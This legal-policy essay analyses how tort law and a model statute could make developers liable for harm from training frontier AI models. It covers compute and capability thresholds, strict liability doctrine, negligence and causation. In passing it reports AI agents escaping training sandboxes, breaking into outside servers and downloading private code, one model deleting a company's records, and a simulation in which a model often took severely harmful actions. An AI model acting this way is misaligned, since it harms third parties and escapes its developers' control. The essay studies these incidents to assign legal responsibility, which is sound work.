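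This would make no difference to Moonshot under a compute threshold, since removing some material hardly changes the number of operations. Under a capability test, it would make a difference only if the pass mark fell between 81% and 90.5%. The number of permitted attempts would matter too. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 81% in three attempts would correspond to about 42% in one. With a pass mark of 50%, the rule would then cover the released model if the test allowed three attempts but not if it allowed only one.

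A harm-based rule would handle the case better. If the rule covered the model, any change that made a costly attack less likely would reduce the damages Moonshot could expect to pay, however far above or below a pass mark the model scored.

A creation-based rule could also prohibit the research behind this comparison. Moonshot could show what the cuts achieved only because it also had a version trained without them. If the law forbade models that scored above 85%, creating that version would have been an offence. A legislature would need to exempt such research, with strict conditions on storing and deleting the more dangerous weights.

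### What the developer knew or intended

A test based on intention is the easiest to apply before a run, because developers know what they are trying to make. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model trained for cybersecurity at every stage, from further pre-training to reinforcement learning. Its developers would almost certainly have expected it to learn about software flaws.

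Moonshot's model became good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, so a rule limited to developers who *meant* to produce that ability would not have covered its training. A rule based on what developers know would cover more. After watching the ability grow in K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could not plausibly claim ignorance if the same thing happened in its next model. But such a rule would favour developers who are inexperienced or avoid testing, because they could more easily claim ignorance.

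The three tests would often disagree, as four invented models show.

| Model | More than 10^26 operations | Measured hacking ability | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general chatbot that turns out to be a poor hacker | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Coding model of 9 × 10^25 operations that turns out to be an excellent hacker | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small model that a criminal trains, unsuccessfully, to write malware | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
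| Small, effective model that a security firm trains to attack its clients' networks with their permission | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the wording |

In the last row, the firm intends to create the ability but doesn't intend anyone to misuse it. XekRung raises the same issue, since much of what a defender needs to know is also useful to an attacker. A statute that requires an intention to create the ability will cover a large part of the security industry, while one that requires an intention to cause harm will cover hardly any AI developers.

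A mental element also makes the rule less strict. If a harm-based statute covered only developers who should have known that their model was dangerous, victims would again have to prove something close to negligence. A knowledge requirement seems more useful in a rule about keeping weights. A developer that unexpectedly trains a forbidden model has arguably done nothing blameworthy, but one that sees the test results and keeps the model without telling anyone has acted deliberately.

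### Checkpoints, copies and derived models

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, in files called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. A run of 30 trillion tokens that saves every 100 billion tokens produces 300 checkpoints. If the model first passes a test of dangerous ability at checkpoint 240 and keeps the ability, the developer has 61 forbidden sets of weights. It may then load thousands of copies of the final set onto the machines that serve its customers.

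Treating each file as a separate offence would make the penalty depend on how often the developer backs up its work. American courts resist multiplying offences when a statute is unclear. In *Bell v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a man who took two women across a state line on the same trip had committed one offence under a statute against transporting women for prostitution, because Congress had not clearly provided for two. A creation-based statute could count one wrong per training run and consider copies only when deciding whether the developer destroyed them all. The problem barely arises under a harm-based rule, since damages depend on the injury.

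Changes made by someone else are harder to classify. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks ways of customising a model, from careful prompting at the low end, through fine-tuning, to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

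For the 1.1 × 10^26 model, a third is about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning all of its weights on ten million tokens would take about 3 × 10^19, roughly a millionth of that, and could remove its safeguards. A test based on compute alone would treat the result as the same model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose combining a compute threshold with a review of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They would also require the original developer to keep the base version, so that investigators can check whether it produces the same harmful output.

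That seems a sounder basis for deciding who created a derived model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases, so a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect such carelessness. The university added the risk, so the law should treat the university as the diagnostic model's creator. If the original model already gave the same wrong answer, the case for holding its developer responsible is much stronger.

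Distillation can pass on an ability from a large model to a smaller one with far less compute than the large model needed. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of a larger model's answers would use 1.2 × 10^23 operations. If the larger model took 1.1 × 10^26, that is about a thousandth as much. The rule could account for this by adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, but that would create a new problem, because text written by large models is now all over the internet and gets into the training data of models that nobody meant to distil.

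A model trained on another model's outputs may also copy only some of its abilities. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why K3 was much better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would have contained little on the subject. If that is right, someone would have to test a model trained this way to find out whether it was dangerous, because knowing which model it copied would not be enough.

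### Dangerous abilities and useful ones

Ramakrishnan objects to capability tests more fundamentally, because he doubts that anyone can draw a clean line through the middle cases. He accepts that designing new pathogens is abnormally dangerous and that sending emails efficiently isn't, even though criminals send emails too. For abilities in between, he compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. In his view, these abilities differ only in how likely they are to lead to serious harm. Deciding where to put the line means weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already does more openly.

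Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that rules that apply before anyone puts a model to a particular use are necessarily blunt, because the same capabilities have both harmful and harmless uses. A model that can write phishing emails can also write marketing copy, and knowledge of virology can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine.

These are good reasons for judges to be wary of inventing a category of abnormally dangerous capabilities case by case. They are weaker reasons against a statute, and Ramakrishnan concedes that legislatures are free to impose strict liability for particular capabilities. Legislatures often set imperfect cutoffs for things that vary by degree. A driver just under the legal alcohol limit is hardly safer than one just over it, but drivers can check a breathalyser reading against the limit before they set out. Rules on dangerous pathogens rely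 on lists for much the same reason.

China has already proposed a distinction within Ramakrishnan's example. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. People will dispute what belongs in each category, but the draft at least treats the more dangerous ability more severely.

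The benefits of publishing are harder to address, because they change over time. Once attackers everywhere have capable models, Ramakrishnan argues, publishing another one may help defenders more than it helps criminals, and strict liability would discourage a developer from doing so. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond what the best existing models can do. A legislature that copied this standard would avoid punishing developers for abilities that everyone already has. As the best models improved, though, it would also permit more dangerous models every year. A fixed list of abilities with a compulsory review every year or two is probably safer, because somebody then has to decide to remove an ability from it.

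A harm-based statute can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the injury. Tsalidis's bill does so in part by setting thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. If a model has helped to kill a hundred people, a court doesn't need to decide in the abstract whether finding flaws in sophisticated code is an abnormally dangerous ability. A creation-based statute has no injury to define, so it should list only a few extreme abilities, such as attacking infrastructure without human help. The list should not include finding flaws in code, because defenders do that every day.

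## Abnormally dangerous activities in tort law

A court could adopt a harm-based rule without legislation by holding that training certain models is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. This doctrine can't support a creation-based rule, because the activity remains lawful and nobody owes damages until it causes harm.

### From a burst reservoir to the Restatements

The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in July 1868. Two mill owners had an engineer and a contractor build them a reservoir. Old mine shafts full of rubbish lay under the site, and when the reservoir filled, the water broke through them and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. The mill owners had to pay for the damage even though only the engineer and the contractor had been careless.

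The Lords approved a rule Mr Justice Blackburn had set out in the court below. A person who collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it there at his peril, and is liable for the natural consequences if it gets out. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, added that the owner must be putting the land to a "non-natural use". If water had gathered there naturally, Fletcher would have had no claim.

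Dangerous weights fit Blackburn's words well. The developer collects something on its premises, for its own purposes, that is harmless while it stays there and mischievous once it gets out. Later English decisions make the comparison much harder, mainly because they require an escape from land. In 1946 the Lords heard the case of a government inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory. She did not allege negligence. The trial judge had found the manufacture of munitions ultrahazardous and held the company strictly liable, but the higher courts disagreed because nothing had left the factory. *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd*, a summary of the case, quotes the Lords' definition of an escape as one from a place under the defendant's occupation or control to a place outside it. Lancaster (1947), in *Torts*, notes that the Lords also hinted that the rule could never cover personal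 injuries.

People now also describe AI agents as escaping. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, writes that OpenAI's agents "escaped their sandbox" in July. But the weights apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers, and only the agents' commands went out. A claimant could reply that commands are no less tangible than vibrations, for which English courts have allowed claims, as Lancaster points out. But according to the case summary *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works*, by 2003 the Lords considered the rule "very much restricted", though they declined to abolish it. An English court is therefore unlikely to revive it for AI.

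American courts developed the idea more broadly. According to LexPlug's *McLane v. Northwest Natural Gas Company*, the Oregon Supreme Court held in 1970 that strict liability for storing large quantities of gas in a populated area could cover a death on the gas company's own premises, so the inspector in the munitions factory might well have won there.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises such rulings in its Restatements. These aren't statutes, but courts often follow them. The first version, from 1938, called an activity "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily carried a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate and was not a matter of common usage. The Second Restatement, in 1977, changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and, in section 520, gave judges six factors to weigh: how likely harm is, how grave it would be, whether reasonable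 care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. In 2010 the Third Restatement returned to two conditions.

### Applying the six factors

Judge Richard Posner explained the reasons for the factors with a New York case from 1822. A balloonist came down in a vegetable garden, and the crowd that rushed to rescue him trampled the vegetables. He had to pay for the damage even though he had not been careless. Some damage was likely, the balloon could have done far worse by crashing into the crowd, and more care would not have helped because nobody could steer a balloon to an exact landing spot.

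In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1990), a railway tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a yard near Chicago. The company that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on decontamination and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. The trial judge found the manufacturer strictly liable, but the Seventh Circuit reversed. Posner wrote in the court's opinion that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". He reasoned that the chemical had leaked because somebody had failed to look after the car, not because acrylonitrile eats through steel. He thought negligence law could deal with the spill because ordinary care could have prevented it.

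Under this approach, the court has to identify what the developer was doing, not just call a set of weights dangerous. Training a model involves several distinct activities, so the table applies the six factors to pre-training, to reinforcement learning in which agents can reach the internet, and to keeping the finished weights.

| Factor | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning online | Keeping the weights |
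|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Very low, since the model takes no actions | Real, since agents have already tried to get out of training environments | Depends on how much thieves want the model |
| Gravity of harm | Slight | Depends on the model's abilities and what it can reach | Grave if the model can attack infrastructure |
| Whether reasonable care eliminates the risk | Probably | Disputed | Probably not, against a determined thief |
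| How common the activity is | Rare at the largest scale | Rare at the largest scale | Rare for unreleased frontier models, common for published ones |
| Suitability of the place | Hardly relevant | A live internet connection may be the wrong "place" | Hardly relevant |
| Value to the community | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Pre-training alone is very different from the balloon case. A plaintiff who wanted a court to call training abnormally dangerous would have to either define training to include reinforcement learning or argue that pre-training is dangerous because of what the developer later does with the model. The gun cases make the second argument very difficult.

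Whether strict liability applies to reinforcement learning depends mostly on whether reasonable care would be enough to prevent harm. Anthropic's test incidents, which a simple check might have prevented, sound like the badly maintained tank car. OpenAI's July incident is closer to the balloon in one respect, because agents got out again even after the company had patched its server. But OpenAI could have cut the agents off from the network entirely. A court would have to decide whether a developer can reasonably train useful agents without network access, and the answer may differ between an agent that writes spreadsheets and one that browses the web.

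The Restatement's comments apply the factor about value to the community mainly to places that depend on a dangerous business. According to the comments, Texas and Oklahoma don't treat a properly run rural oil well as abnormally dangerous, while Kansas and Indiana have reached a different conclusion. A developer might argue in a San Francisco court that the city depends on AI as those states depend on oil. That would be a poor reason to deny damages to a hospital in Ohio, because the people who bear the risk of a model don't live near the company that trained it.

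Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applied the same six factors to a tool that used patients' data to decide who should receive extra care and favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that the tool may well count as abnormally dangerous. Her main reason is that AI's creators don't know precisely what it is doing or how it reaches its conclusions, so it is hard to say what a careful developer should have foreseen. She compares this with the early years of nuclear power.

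Henson's example supports her argument only weakly. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in 2019 and traced it to the tool's use of past health spending as a measure of medical need, which a careful developer could have checked for. Her article also concerns using AI rather than training it. She would remove two factors from the test, common usage and suitability of the place, because they fit AI badly. A state's highest court could make that change, but until one does, plaintiffs must argue under the existing test.

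### The two conditions of the Third Restatement

Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

The condition that everyone takes reasonable care matters a great deal for AI. Read literally, it excludes the risk of misuse, because a burglar who steals a model's weights isn't taking reasonable care, and neither is a customer who uses a model to write malware. It leaves only the risk that a model will do harm even when its developer, its users and the people it encounters all take reasonable care.

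A danger from an advanced model can be foreseeable even if nobody can predict exactly what the model will do. A blaster can foresee that flying rock may break windows without knowing which rock will hit which window. Similarly, a developer that has watched its agents break out of several test environments can foresee that another agent may do so, even if it can't say how. The first developer to meet an entirely new kind of misbehaviour would have a better argument that the danger was unforeseeable.

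Scholars disagree more openly about common usage. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote the Noema essay about the texting driver, argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage because they require enormous computing power. The Restatement's older comments on explosives support his argument. They classify the manufacture and storage of explosives as uncommon because comparatively few people do either, even though many builders depend on explosives. For Weil, though, the key issue is whether the risk remains highly significant when developers take care.

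Ramakrishnan replies that more developers, including foreign ones, will soon be able to make models with highly dangerous capabilities, so the activity will look increasingly common. Common usage rules out strict liability under the Third Restatement but only weighs against it under the Second.

His prediction about capabilities is probably right, but it may not settle the legal point. If the number of companies that can train such models rose from five to fifty, training them would still be far rarer than driving, the standard example of a common activity. Developers have a better argument in the Third Restatement's commentary, which treats power lines and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings in a community. Chatbots now similarly reach a large part of the population. But that comparison suits deployment better than training, because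 a training run takes place inside a data centre and the public has no contact with it.

### Stored explosives and stolen weights

In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held two companies liable for an explosion that four young men had set off at an explosives store outside Anchorage. The men broke in on 7 December 1973 and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the store a day or two earlier. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up and damaged buildings more than two miles away. Du Pont leased the store from the federal government, and Yukon Equipment ran it. Both were held liable even though the government had set the land aside for storing explosives and the store apparently complied with federal rules.

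The majority declined to use the six factors for explosives. They thought weighing the degree of risk, the difficulty of avoiding it and the suitability of the place was too much like a negligence analysis, and more than a century of decisions had already settled the question. They added that the store would have met five of the factors and arguably the sixth. One judge agreed with the result but would have applied the factors to reach it.

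The companies also argued that the thieves' crime relieved them of liability. Under Alaskan law, it would have done so only if, in hindsight, it seemed "highly extraordinary" that storing explosives had led to this harm. The companies knew that intruders had broken into their stores at least six times before, and an explosion was the kind of harm that storing explosives there threatened to cause. The court held that the companies did not need to have foreseen the precise details.

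This case is the most useful precedent for people harmed by stolen weights. A frontier developer knows that criminals and foreign governments want its models, much as du Pont knew about the burglaries, and misuse by a thief is one of the main dangers of keeping the weights. But the explosion happened at the store, while a thief would run a stolen model somewhere else, perhaps months later. Stolen weights are more like the explosives that the young men had carried off on their earlier visit. The court did not have to decide whether du Pont would have been liable if the men had used those explosives to blow open a safe in Seattle, which is a much harder question.

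Other states' courts are less generous to victims. Some apply strict liability to stored explosives only if the owner keeps them in an unsuitable place. Ramakrishnan cites a 2013 North Carolina decision, *Bridges v. Parrish*, where the court said that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make the owner automatically liable when someone else takes it and uses it in a crime. A developer whose model was stolen would cite that case.

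The Alaskan companies were liable because they stored the explosives, and it made no difference who had manufactured them. The case therefore supports strict liability for whoever holds a model's weights. If a laboratory trains a model and keeps the only copy, it is liable as the holder. If it sells the weights to a bank and a thief steals them from the bank, the precedent suggests that the bank is liable.

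### Guns and the supply of models

In July 1982, during an escape from Rocky Butte Jail in Oregon, an inmate shot Irving Burkett with a .22 handgun small enough to hide on a belt buckle. Burkett sued two gun companies. A federal judge dismissed his product liability and negligence claims, so he argued that designing, making and selling such a gun was an abnormally dangerous activity. The federal court asked Oregon's highest court whether state law allowed that claim.

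In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court held that making and selling a gun is not an abnormally dangerous activity. The court had earlier imposed strict liability for burning fields, spraying herbicide from the air, storing gas and blasting with dynamite. It reasoned that those activities were dangerous in themselves, while making and selling a gun is dangerous only because of what someone may do with it afterwards. The court suggested that *using* such a gun might arguably qualify, and noted that every other common law jurisdiction to consider the question had refused to extend the doctrine to makers of non-defective products.

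The judges relied partly on a federal appeal in Louisiana, where Judge John Minor Wisdom had cited the Restatement's comment that the doctrine protects people "in the vicinity" of the activity. Storing dynamite in a city endangers the neighbours directly, whereas selling a handgun doesn't hurt anybody until a third party acts.

These cases are a serious obstacle to a claim against a developer whose customer misuses a model. If someone buys access to a chatbot and uses it to plan a robbery, the developer looks much like the gun company. The comparison is nearly as close for a developer that releases open weights, because it supplies a finished product and others decide how to use it. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the theory faces serious difficulty in court, at least against developers who release dangerous models.

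When an agent breaks into a company during training, by contrast, the developer itself is running the model for its own purposes, and no customer or criminal comes between the developer and the victim. In the terms of *Burkett*, this is closer to using the gun than to selling it. If the doctrine applies to AI at all, it should apply most easily to such harm before release, which product liability doesn't cover.

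### Which injuries count

The Second and Third Restatements deal with physical harm to people, land or movable property, and a data breach fits that description poorly. When OpenAI's agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face, Hugging Face still had its own copy. Claude Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records is closer to property damage, but American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether deleting data is physical damage.

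The doctrine also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a company's blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is dangerous for its flying rock and shaking ground, not for its effect on mink. Similarly, if a court found training abnormally dangerous because a model might disable a power station, a patient harmed by that model's bad medical advice would still need to prove negligence or a defective product.

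A rule that courts developed in this way would therefore cover much less than a well-drafted harm-based statute. Of the hypothetical harms between March and August, the emptied bank account would not be covered, because the loss is purely financial. Coverage of the wiped server and the escaped worm would be doubtful. The attack on the brother is a physical injury, but the court might decide that it was not the kind the rule covers. Only the hospital shutdown seems likely to qualify, if it injured patients, and the developer would then rely on the gun cases and blame the thief.

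A legislature could avoid most of these problems by declaring training abnormally dangerous and listing the injuries it wanted to cover.

### Whether negligence law can question the decision to train

No court appears to have ruled on whether training or deploying an AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. The first major suits against chatbot companies, many of them about suicides, rest mainly on negligence and product liability. Scholars are therefore debating what courts should do, and much of their disagreement is about how well negligence law already works.

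Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Even if he drives carefully, the extra miles put more pedestrians at risk. Yet hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. If drivers were strictly liable, he would have to pay for the extra accidents, so he would take the scenic route only if it was worth that much to him.

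In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies the same reasoning to frontier AI, likening its development to blasting and to keeping a tiger. He extends the argument in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent" rather than from poor precautions. In those cases, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". The victim would lose a negligence claim even if the developer should never have started the training run.

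Henson reaches a similar conclusion because harm is hard to foresee. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste, which can still pose serious risks after everyone has taken care.

Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to develop a risky model can be described as doing too much of an activity or, just as easily, as doing it carelessly. He relies on the English cricket case and on *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 diet drug case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company's duty of care ranges from giving a warning to not selling the drug at all. Jurors are also unlikely to draw fine economic distinctions. Under California's standard instructions, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

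He adds that a developer would be foolish to tell a jury that it had released a dangerous model because nobody knew how to make it safer, since that would invite punitive damages. He found no AI company that had tried this defence to a claim about dangerously misaligned behaviour. The companies had all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on the general principle. A court *can* find it negligent to do something that nobody can do safely. But his authorities support him less on training than on release. In the cricket case, the injured woman lost because the House of Lords thought the risk too small. *Lance* is about putting a drug on the market, and a developer that only trained a model could argue that it did nothing comparable. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this sort before a jury hears them, and the Third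 Restatement specifically mentions that such a ruling can suit claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent. So Weil may be wrong about what negligence law permits but still fairly predict what many judges would do with a claim about training.

### Benefits that the developer can't charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer that must pay for all the harm its models do, but can't charge for all the good, will train too few of them. Suppose a developer is considering two training runs. Each would earn it $50 million and, even after every reasonable precaution, cause an expected $80 million of harm to outsiders. The runs differ only in how much they benefit people who don't pay the developer.

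| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before damages | $50 million | $50 million |
| Benefit to other people | $60 million | $10 million |
| Remaining expected harm | $80 million | $80 million |
| Worth doing for society? | Yes, by $30 million | No, by $20 million |
| If courts examine only precautions | Developer trains | Developer trains |
| Under strict liability | Developer doesn't train | Developer doesn't train |

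Strict liability stops both a harmful training run and a useful one, while negligence law as Weil describes it allows both. Under Ramakrishnan's account of negligence law, a court could distinguish the two runs if it could estimate the figures.

An English judge answered this objection in 1880, when he said of a dangerous machine that if its profits could not cover the damage it did, the public would be better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that liability has probably driven useful products such as vaccines off the market, or reduced their supply. Liability could also push developers away from particular customers, because selling chatbots to the public, some of whom are mentally ill, brings more lawsuits than selling equally profitable services to businesses.

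Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, offered a better answer in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). He would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. In the example, a subsidy of $60 million for Run A and $10 million for Run B would lead the developer to carry out only A. Shavell also opposes the common-usage condition, so he would not drop strict liability merely because many more firms had learned to train dangerous models. Weil likewise favours grants, tax credits or prizes for beneficial AI.

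Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate the right subsidies for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the wrong incentives about individual requests. Suppose a model can write code that is usually helpful but occasionally helps a criminal. Answering requests for such code earns the developer $1 million, gives users another $10 million of value and causes $3 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer saves $2 million by making the model refuse. A $60 million grant doesn't change that, because the developer gets the money either way. Only a payment for answering that kind of request would help, and Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to design one.

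This objection is strong against strict liability for everything a released model does, but much weaker against strict liability for harm during training and testing, when the public isn't yet using the model. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server during training, the developer can reduce its exposure by isolating the agent better, without depriving any user of a useful answer. A general research subsidy of the kind Shavell has in mind would work reasonably well at this stage. Setting it at about the right size would require estimating the benefits of training, but a court that weighed those benefits in a negligence case would need the same estimate.

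Ramakrishnan accepts that his objection loses most of its force when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Such behaviour is strong evidence that the developer was careless, so making the developer pay is unlikely to suppress much of value. He would handle these cases under negligence law. If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer carelessness without hearing exactly what went wrong. He would let a jury draw the same inference when a model does something close to a crime, or even require the developer to prove that it had taken care.

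If victims don't have to prove negligence, they have less reason to search a company's records, which has often uncovered useful evidence in lawsuits over other dangerous products. Ramakrishnan doesn't think this should stop courts from imposing strict liability. Victims would still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing because it can increase their damages, and it seems unfair to make them work harder for the public's benefit. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges in its suit over his death that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a single week.

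If the burden of proof were reversed, negligence would differ fairly little from strict liability. A developer could still avoid liability by showing that it had been careful, which gives it a reason to be careful even when the possible damages exceed everything it owns. Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence to some purely economic and emotional injuries, where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. That change would help Hugging Face more than a ruling that training is abnormally dangerous, because the company could recover financial losses that the Restatements leave out.

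## Linking a later injury to the developer who trained the model

A victim who no longer has to prove fault still has to prove most of the case. Under a harm-based rule, a hospital that sues over a cyberattack has to prove which model took part and that the model caused the damage. It also has to persuade the court that the damage wasn't too remote from the training.

### Which model it was, and whether it made a difference

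Strict liability does make causation simpler. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct made the difference, which may mean comparing the model with a better-trained one. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models roughly 30%. If the newer models misbehave only where Mythos 5 would have done so too, training Mythos 5 to their standard would have prevented

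(80 − 30) / 80 = 62.5%

of the harmful actions. Civil courts ask what is more likely than not, so 62.5% would be enough. But few victims will have such a simulation, and Anthropic could answer that it didn't yet know how to train the newer models. Under strict liability, the victim needs to prove only that Mythos 5 did the damage.

Even proving which model was involved can be difficult. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer usually has the records. Anthropic, for example, discovered its break-ins by searching its own logs. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis argues that victims can't prove negligence because only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. The same is true of evidence about which model was involved, yet the model bill neither requires developers to keep logs nor shifts the burden of proving causation. A legislature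 could add a rule that courts will presume a developer's model was involved if the developer fails to produce logs it should have kept.

That presumption wouldn't work for published weights, because the developer never had logs of what other people did with them. Open release can make harm harder to trace, so a liability rule may reward the riskier choice. Suppose selling access to a model would cause $10 million of expected harm, and victims could trace 90% of it to the developer. Publishing the weights would cause $30 million of expected harm, and victims could trace 20% of it. The developer would expect to pay $9 million if it sold access and $6 million if it published the weights. Making liability depend on training doesn't solve this, since the victim still has to find out who trained the model.

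Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify the defendant who caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue several manufacturers, with each liable in proportion to its market share. This approach is harder to apply to AI models because those manufacturers all made the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do, and nobody knows how many criminals use each downloadable model.

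A developer may also admit that a criminal used its model but argue that another would have served as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. If a criminal could have used K3 instead, and K3 solves nothing that K3.1 Pro can't, the newer model was necessary in

(81 − 33.3) / 81 ≈ 59%

of its successes. If the next-best model had solved half the tasks, the figure would be only 38%, and the victim would lose. On this reasoning, two developers of equally dangerous models could each escape liability by pointing to the other. A court might well reject it, since someone who burns down a house is liable even if another arsonist would have burned it down the next day. A statute could remove the doubt by telling courts to ignore models that the criminal didn't use.

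### The model bill that names training

The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, Tsalidis's model bill of July 2026, is the clearest text that attaches liability to training. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, and a separate clause makes a frontier developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes.

The bill defines a frontier developer as a person that has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The threshold is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. Companies that manage the developer's AI work from day to day also count as frontier developers, but passive investors don't. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and is capable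 of causing catastrophic harm. The bill excludes models that a developer designs and deploys for a single, well-defined task.

Tsalidis's summary applies the compute threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the developer's training runs. Under the bill, a laboratory that has once used more than 10^26 operations in a training run is also liable for a dangerous small model that it trained with a thousandth of that compute. The bill therefore covers dangerous small models that a large laboratory distils from its larger ones. It does not cover a small firm that has never conducted such a run, however dangerous the firm's model is.

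The bill's thresholds for "catastrophic" harm cover more than single disasters. The 100 deaths can occur in one event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. A hundred separate suicides encouraged by one developer's chatbots could therefore qualify, but each family suing would have to prove that the developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths as well as their relative's. Property damage also adds up, toward a threshold of $1 billion. If a model does $600 million of damage to a factory in January, the owner has no claim under this threshold, but gains one if the same model does another $600 million of damage elsewhere in November.

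The bill makes only frontier developers liable. It exempts deployers, firms that build a model into their own products, resellers, cloud companies, suppliers of tools and data, ordinary users and accredited universities. The exemption doesn't protect a company that shares day-to-day management with the developer. It also doesn't affect liability under other law, so people harmed by a hospital's careless use of a model could still sue the hospital for negligence.

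Victims may sue individually or as a class, within six years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. Contract terms that cap damages or force victims into arbitration have no effect. A state's attorney general can also seek court orders and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure.

The bill voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one, so that developers cannot pass the cost to their customers. Read literally, this would also void a developer's liability insurance, because the insurer promises to indemnify the developer. Tsalidis almost certainly did not intend this, and a legislature should exempt insurers.

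### Misuse, modification, theft and disobedience

Even after a victim proves that a model contributed to an injury, a court may decide that the injury is too remote from the model's training for the developer to be liable. Lawyers call this question "proximate cause", and the answer depends largely on who or what came between the training and the injury.

A customer who asks a model to write malware has chosen to commit a crime. Courts hesitate to hold a supplier liable for a buyer's crime, as the gun cases show, but are more willing to if the supplier should have expected it. The model bill is meant to cover misuse, since the example of catastrophe in Tsalidis's summary is helping to develop a bioweapon. But the bill never mentions criminals. It covers harm "caused by" a model, and a developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. The drafters could settle the point by adding that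 a third party's crime is no defence.

Under the bill, a developer can be liable for harm caused by its model after another firm has modified it. Suppose a start-up removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the altered model disrupts a power grid. The start-up is not liable because it has never conducted a training run of 10^26 operations. The original developer is liable because the "chain of development" includes whoever made the base model. If a second frontier developer had done the fine-tuning, both developers would be liable.

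The Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill would treat the original developer more leniently. It regards the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. A developer could seldom rely on that exception when someone removes safeguards, because this happens often enough to be foreseeable. The exception would be easier to use if the third party had added an entirely new danger. The catastrophic harm bill would be fairer with a similar exception. As drafted, it excludes a developer only if the developer's contribution was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause.

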